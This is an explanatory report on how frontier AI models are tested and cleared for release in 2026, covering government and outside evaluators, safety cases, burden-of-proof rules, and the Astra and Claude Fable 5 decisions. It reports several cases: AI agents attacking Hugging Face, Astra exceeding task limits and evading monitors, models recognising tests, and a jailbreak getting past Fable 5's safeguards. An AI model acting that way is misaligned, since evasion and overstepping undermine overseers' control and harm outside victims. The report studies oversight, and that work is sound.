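In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing before and after a model's public release, as well as joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models still unreleased.

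Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from across the government can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow it to happen in classified settings. This is the main thing a government tester can offer that a private one can't. Someone who knows how real weapons programmes work, or how state hackers break into networks, can tell whether a model's answer is dangerous or only sounds dangerous.

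CAISI has not published a pass mark. Its stated aims are to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and keep the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition. The figure of 40 evaluations therefore shows how much testing took place, but not whether any results should have delayed a launch.

A chemistry benchmark that the centre developed with the company Scale AI also has no limit that separates a pass from a fail. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test, DualChem, contains 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models mostly answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk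 was high and the benefit low, which is a useful warning about safeguards.

The centre's previous director lost the job in April, within days of starting it. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*), and in August members of Congress began asking why.

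Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year. The claim about reporting lines comes from anonymous sources, so it is less certain than the halt in publication, which anyone can observe.

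In October, CAISI also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. One is to confirm that agents are contained before letting them resume work, which is relevant to what happened at OpenAI in early July.

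### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, creates a separate route for government testing. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the process. A small group of national security officials builds classified benchmarks for advanced hacking ability. The director of the NSA then decides which models meet the classified threshold to count as "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for access to these models for up to 30 days before they go to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

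Participation is voluntary. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

The timing is one of the order's better features, because the government gets the model before a limited release and not just before the public launch. Thirty days is close to what AISI needs for a full sequence of tests, but it is the maximum and leaves little time to repair a model and test it again. The order's benchmarks measure hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen would apparently not meet the threshold. The government would have to find that danger through CAISI's agreements instead.

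Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that a White House official said the detailed framework was complete by its deadline. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still not public on 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not look up the procedure or the threshold.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it, and that no independent expert can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess.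 Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since none exist.

This change seems sensible, though it would add some time and cost. But it would do more to make the assessors independent of the developers than of the government, because the research centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

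There are serious arguments for keeping tests and their thresholds secret. Once test questions circulate widely, developers may train models on them, and the scores no longer measure ability. Scale kept the DualChem questions private for this reason. Hacking benchmarks may also contain methods or software flaws that the government does not want other states to learn. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust its model to score just below it. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer, who has introduced a bill for compulsory reviews, also says that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

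These are good reasons to hide the questions and perhaps the exact score, though developers can still be told what the tests assess. They are much weaker reasons to hide who carries out each step, how a developer can challenge a designation, or how many models the government has tested.

### AISI's part

Like CAISI, AISI has no legal power to do more than advise. But its budget is about eight times as large, according to Associated Press figures, and it publishes detailed results.

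AISI's September 2026 findings on Astra show why publication matters. A reader who had seen only OpenAI's honeypot result would have thought that Astra stayed within its limits far more reliably than it did in AISI's simulation. AISI also found that clearer instructions almost eliminated the problem, which gave companies using the model a practical step: stating the limits of a task explicitly.

### Private evaluators on short visits

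Private evaluators have worked with developers since GPT-4. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 assessments that the organisation did in partnership with a developer between March 2023 and September 2026, most recently on Claude Opus 5.5. It also lists three done without company involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR did not need permission for those because anyone can examine a model whose weights are public, but this is possible only after release.

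Outside investigators' visits can be very short. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI at first gave the three investigators two days on site, according to Mother Jones. It invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had more material than they could read, so they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis. This investigation came after an incident, but a short schedule has the same effect on testing before a release.

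Giving outside testers more time with a model just before release would not solve everything. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises giving outsiders only the final checkpoint shortly before release. It cites the dangers of internal use and models' ability to recognise tests. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, which no test of the model alone can reveal. Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. This is clearly right, since the model behind most of the attack was never going to be released.

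Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from more of them, but METR had already tried a different method that supports the argument. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sent each company a private report and then published a joint one. It assessed companies instead of individual models and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a launch was coming. A developer can't avoid this assessment by keeping a model in-house, although it can decline to take part.

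### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press.

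Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. The METR team has six members, according to a security consultant in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He welcomed the step but wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's own documents. Anthropic had used the analogy of bank examiners, and he pointed out that large banks have whole teams of them. Six people can still do a lot by checking a few important claims properly, but they can't give general assurance about everything else.

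OpenAI's programme came a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Their tasks and main restrictions are as follows.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's approval for substantive talks with staff |
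| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for outside testing. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will work on site with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many past test records and the company's safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says this access is not comparable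 to "employee-like" access.

Apollo's access is also limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts them, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR, which produced the report, that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with staff matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

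Altman promised more than OpenAI has delivered. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, and a company that held the July models has good reason to be careful about who can access its systems.

None of the four teams will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter article that welcomes the programme but criticises its limits. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027 and lasting about eight weeks, should come closer to this, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results influence release decisions, which outsiders have been unable to see.

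By the start of December 2026, both companies had begun to act on their pledges. The access Anthropic describes is broader than OpenAI's, but METR's published assessments will be a better guide to how it works in practice. Transluce's first pilot will run until mid-January and Apollo's until about March, so OpenAI's programme is unlikely to produce much public evidence before 2027.

### Money, access and publication

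Evaluators differ in whether they take payment from AI companies. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to, and free use of, their models. Transluce is taking no fee for its pilot, but OpenAI will pay for the computing power and provide equipment and desks. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports.

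A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's arrangement conflicts with that. Anthropic's own conditions for independence are that evaluators hold no equity in the developer and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well be large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose a valuable partner over an unwelcome finding.

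Refusing fees, however, keeps evaluators small. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay for this work and sees no viable way to sustain it without an answer. One option would be a common fund that developers pay into, while someone else assigns the evaluators.

Developers' control over access is probably a bigger threat to evaluators' independence than payment is. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer to give it access next time, and can't easily replace that access. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each staff member it sends, and OpenAI can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These grounds are legitimate but broad enough to exclude an awkward critic. Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information because of technical difficulty,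 security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

Outside evaluators also rely on the company's employees to tell them about problems they wouldn't otherwise know to ask about. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, CNBC reports. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside teams investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to volunteer information.

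According to publication terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

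The restriction on internal models is harder to defend, because an internal model caused most of the damage in July and the victims were outsiders. If Transluce finds something alarming in a model that OpenAI uses only in-house, the public will not hear of it. The complete findings will go only as far as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company.

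### Effects on released models

There is little public evidence that outside tests have changed particular models before release. CAISI says its agreements encourage voluntary product improvements, but its May announcement gives no example. The effects on public knowledge are much easier to document. METR's investigation established how many agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and AISI's tests of Astra revealed a behaviour that OpenAI's honeypot had missed.

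Outside tests may have changed models more than the public record shows. A developer that fixes a fault before launch may have no reason to publicize it, and the evaluator may not be free to. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish. That protects users when the finding is a way to break the safeguards, but a report might then describe only the repaired model, and readers wouldn't know how bad the original was.

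Developers could fix this in their system cards with little extra work. For each serious outside finding, the developer could publish the original result, the change it made, and the result when the same evaluator retested the model. If it made no change, it could explain why. It could withhold details that would help an attacker until it had fixed the problem.

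## How a developer decides whether to release

After the developer's staff and any outside evaluators report their results, someone at the company has to decide what to do with the model. The decision procedure matters most when the results are unclear, as they often are for frontier models.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can object

Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards. Senior leadership then makes the decision, so the group can advise against a launch but can't block one.

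OpenAI has added checks since its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before outside customers get it. This improves on a single decision before launch. However, the company says only that its judgements "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it is unclear which decisions the group has to see.

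In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) sort the framework's provisions by how strongly they bind OpenAI, from actions it requires of itself to actions it merely allows. They conclude that the framework leaves the chief executive free to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. But the company's leaders decide what counts as sufficient, so the promise mainly commits them to following their own judgement. Coggins and colleagues studied the text of OpenAI's policy, not the company's conduct, and OpenAI can be more cautious than the text requires.

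Most other developers' frameworks are vaguer about who decides. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often qualify major steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described a similar position in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. These gaps should be easier to close than the lack of numerical limits, since a company that copied its competitors' best governance provisions would score 75% on governance.

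A procedure also needs a way for staff to object. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with organisations that suffered famous accidents. In each case, staff had raised concerns and their superiors had overruled them, both through the proper channels. The paper recommends that companies document safety objections, answer them in writing, and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to launch. It also recommends giving safety staff the authority to delay a deployment without those managers being able to override them.

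A useful record of the decision would include the exact model version, the test results, the recommendation, any objections and the answers to them, the name of the person who decided, and the reasons. It should also list the findings that would reopen the decision. Without that list, staff who discover a problem after the launch have to start the argument again.

More people would see the evidence under the White House Accord of September 2026. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: the company's internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees both sets of reports. As described there, none of the four has the power to block a release.

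### The possible outcomes

A developer can release the model to everyone, release it with restrictions, send it back for changes and new tests, hold it, abandon it, or withdraw it after release.

A developer can restrict who uses a model or which of its abilities they can use. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted American organisations that work on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, whereas OpenAI released Astra widely but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. A developer can also make changes and retest, as OpenAI did with its long-running model in July 2026.

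A developer can put a training run on hold as well as a release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, by which time it had put new security requirements in place. It later held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Whenever a developer imposes a hold or restriction, it should also set the condition for ending it. Otherwise the hold or restriction may end when the company most wants the model, regardless of the risk. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October, after adding safeguards and barring internet access, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. A stronger condition for resuming would have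 required outsiders to search for such vulnerabilities first and OpenAI to fix the ones they found.

### Two rules for the burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has to prove what. The developer may let a model advance unless someone shows that it is unsafe, or it may require positive evidence of safety, judged by people independent of those who want to launch the model.

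The same test results can lead to opposite decisions. In the earlier example, a company may release a chatbot only if attackers get past its safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts. If 3 of 100 test attempts succeed, the measured rate is three times the limit, but a system exactly at the limit would have 3 or more successful attacks about 8% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers have therefore not shown that the system is over the limit. They have not shown that it is under the limit either, because the true rate could be more than 7%.

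The table applies both rules to several possible results, with 95% confidence required of whoever has the burden of proof.

| Attempts | Successful attacks | Release unless shown to be over 1% | Release only if shown to be under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Release | Hold |
| 100 | 3 | Release | Hold |
| 100 | 4 | Hold | Hold |
| 300 | 0 | Release | Release |

A company's incentive to test also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the system's true failure rate is 3%. If the burden is on those who want to delay, the company is free to release with no tests at all, has about a 97% chance of being free to release after 10 attempts, and has about a 65% chance after 100. The company therefore benefits from testing less. If the burden is on those who want to release, 10 attempts can never be enough, so the company has to run more.

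Requiring positive evidence holds back some safe systems, and users lose the benefits of those systems. The more permissive rule is sensible for faults that cause little harm and that engineers can fix quickly, and most software companies follow something like it. That rule is much harder to defend when the harms are severe and irreversible.

Organisations can also reverse the burden of proof without deciding to. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued against flying because cold weather might make the rockets' seals fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. Barkett and colleagues argue that pressure from a delayed schedule had gradually caused such a reversal. Engineers had once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 those urging caution had to prove that it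 was unsafe.

The paper claims that the same reversal has already happened at AI companies, but it gives no measurements to support this, and OpenAI's decision to pause work on Astra before anyone had proved the model dangerous is a counterexample. The comparison still helps identify which rule a company is using. If people in a launch meeting spend their time asking whether the critics have proved their case, the burden of proof is on the critics, regardless of the company's published framework.

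Independent judges matter because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. A manager whose bonus or reputation depends on the launch can sincerely believe that weak evidence is adequate. If such managers apply the stricter rule, it may work much like the permissive one.

### Safety cases

A safety case presents positive evidence in a form that others can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them.

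Stelling and colleagues distinguish three usual arguments that a frontier AI model is safe: that it lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, and that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks dangerous hacking ability, because its own tests found that Astra can break into well-protected systems. The company has to rely on the safeguards and on the model's behaviour.

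Apollo Research's assessment inside OpenAI, which began in November, is an example. The overall claim would be that OpenAI's models are not covertly working against the company. Apollo is examining four narrower claims, which thezvi quotes from its announcement. The table pairs each with evidence that could support it and a doubt that an honest safety case would have to include.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Doubt to state |
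|---|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer | Training data and records of changes made during training | Graders may have rewarded bad behaviour that nobody noticed |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion | Test results from several versions | Models can often recognise a test |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring records and flagged actions | The monitors may have missed attempts |
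| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Tests in which models try to evade the monitors | Astra sometimes evaded them |

The argument connects these claims. A clean record of internal use means little unless the monitors would have caught an attempt, so the claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. If the evidence on detection is weak, more months of clean records barely help. A developer writing a safety case has to state this dependence, which readers of an ordinary system card would have to work out for themselves.

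OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody predicted.

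The proposal includes stronger powers than OpenAI's release procedure. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior people, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the document, and each could veto the run. The executives responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if staff failed to acknowledge an urgent safety alert in time.

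However, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They could therefore give a chief scientist a veto over a training run without giving one over a launch. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced and acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

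One objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want a particular conclusion. An engineer who has to argue that a model is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may leave out a doubt that no one else would think of. A long, well-organised document can then make a weak claim look strong. The vetoes in OpenAI's proposal only partly solve this problem, because everyone who holds one works for the company.

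Supporters can reply that any report on a launch has this bias, and that a safety case at least gives independent reviewers specific claims to challenge. If a reviewer shows that the monitors miss most attempts at sabotage, that disproves one claim, and everyone can see which others depend on it. This reply is good if reviewers have enough time and access, and if their objections can stop the launch. At the US Federal Aviation Administration, managers overruled their own engineers' concerns about the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed.

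Companies could also ask a second team to write the opposing case. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar exercise called a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine before a deployment that it has gone wrong and work out which decisions could plausibly have led to the failure. This takes skilled staff a few days and doesn't depend on giving outsiders access.

### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

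OpenAI put Astra on general release 27 days after its first public warning about the model's hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on tests over the previous few days and expert opinion, it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

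At this point OpenAI required proof that Astra was safe. It had not established that Astra was at the Critical level, and a company that waited for proof of that before acting could have continued as before.

The further tests were thorough in some respects. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included material about those flaws, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also took over a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a single file.

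In a 1 September announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It was still running a new round of red-teaming at the time. It released the model two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions that new rounds of automated red-teaming had taken place by then.

OpenAI gave these main reasons for its confidence. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters check requests and answers, and a monitor can stop the model if it appears to exceed its instructions. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

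Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned these precautions might slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. The company adopted them anyway, which is some evidence that it took the danger seriously.

The weakness is in how OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient. A refusal rate of 91.5% means the model did not refuse about 1 request in 12. The filters behind it may catch most of those, but OpenAI did not publish a limit on how many could get through all the layers. Five of the seven points in its safety overview compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better on most measures, but GPT-5.6 Sol was only at the High level, so safeguards better than its own could still be too weak for a more dangerous model.

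In one of those comparisons, OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company released Astra anyway, partly because it had evaded the monitors mostly in tests where it was instructed to, and partly because it broke security restrictions less often in other tests.

That reasoning may be correct, but it reverses the burden of proof. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. By the same standard, in September it would have had to rule out that Astra would evade the safeguards, and its own findings suggest that it could not. The framework allows OpenAI to apply this looser standard to safeguards. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, both during development and before release, but OpenAI's own leaders judge whether they do.

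### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 on a different argument. Before the launch, its own staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden cyber abilities. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, and planned to make such methods hard to find, watch for successful attacks and shut them down quickly. To support this plan, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

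In the statement reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), Anthropic argues that this strategy made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. OpenAI claimed Astra's remaining risk was low enough in itself, but gave no figure. Anthropic's claim is easier to check because testers can give the same tasks to a competitor's model. However, this comparison makes the acceptable level of risk depend on what other companies have already released.

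The suspension came three days after the launch. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide.

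The government's criterion for suspending access to Fable 5 is unclear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order. The apparent cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of the safeguards. With this method, Fable 5 identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could use one.

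Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, that the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also argued, in the statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the industry would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

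Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and officials may have known things they did not put in the letter. But the objection is sound if a narrow jailbreak was the criterion, because every developer's safeguards have flaws of this kind. A better criterion would be whether the jailbreak gives attackers important help they couldn't get from models already available. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon finding would probably not have met it. This criterion would need an exception for cases where existing models are themselves too dangerous.

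During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the Commerce Department and CAISI to add a filter, leaving the model itself unchanged. The filter detects requests that use the reported method and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports the company's claim that the filter blocks the method in more than 99% of test cases. The commerce secretary lifted the restrictions on both models in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted organisations.

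The 99% figure is evidence that Anthropic fixed the fault that apparently caused the suspension. It is weak evidence about other jailbreaks, and the earlier red-teaming is still a better guide to those.

During the suspension, a former White House adviser argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a release approved. He predicted that officials would keep refusing until they had a standard, but they relented sooner. Fable 5 returned within three weeks, and the limited rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the government had also asked the company to restrict, lasted two weeks. In August, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the process still had no published criteria. A developer preparing its next launch could see that the government had eventually agreed to both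 releases, but could not tell which evidence had persuaded it.

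## When the law can require a test or stop a release

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. American states require developers to publish documents, the EU can restrict a model already on its market, and China reviews public services before launch. Bills in Congress would let the federal government hold back a model or suspend it. These laws and bills differ in what triggers a review, who tests the model, how long the review can take, what standard the model must meet, and what happens if the model fails or the reviewer never responds.

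### Laws in force or already enacted

| Law | Trigger | Who tests | Time limit | Criterion | Failure or silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Developer notifies the Commission within two weeks; no review period | "Systemic risk", with no figure | Commission can restrict or recall the model; silence delays nothing |
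| California's SB 53 and similar state laws | Release of a new or substantially changed frontier model | Mainly the developer | Report due before or at release | The developer's own framework | Fines for violations; no approval needed |
| China's 2023 measures | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | The developer, with official review | None in the measures | Mainly rules on content | Launch waits for the filing |

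The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including through adversarial testing. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. One way they can show that they comply is to follow the Code of Practice, which includes risk acceptance criteria.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The condition for demanding a recall is looser than the condition for demanding milder measures. The Commission can demand a recall wherever that is "necessary and appropriate", but it can demand measures to reduce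 a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

The EU AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Its duties apply to models that developers place on the EU market, so a research model that a company never releases may fall outside them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are similar. None of the three requires state approval before release. No official has to read the report first, and a report published on launch day can't delay the launch. California passed further laws on outside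 verification in September 2026.

These state laws can make a company's own framework enforceable. If a framework promised that attackers would get past the safeguards in fewer than 1% of attempts, a developer that released a model with a 3% rate would be breaking the law. But few frameworks contain limits like this, and the laws give companies a reason not to add any, because a vague promise is harder to break.

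China's rules come closest to approval before release. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes measures from 2023 that require providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. China's technical standard TC260-003, from 2024, also sets a numerical pass mark. It calls for people to check the answers to at least 1,000 sampled questions and find at least 90% of them acceptable. The standard mostly covers forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the state, so a model could pass and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

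### Stopping a release without an AI safety law

In June 2026 the US government stopped Claude Fable 5 under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the order. One is a 2018 power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

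Both were new uses of the law. Three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had held that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

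The order also had no review by other agencies. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). When the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, it wrote in its letter, without elaborating, that Anthropic had agreed to work on "protocols and standards", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

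The government can therefore stop a release within hours, but a court might reject its legal grounds, and other developers have no criterion to prepare for. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department may be limited to private, one-off directives unless the government considers broader safety rules.

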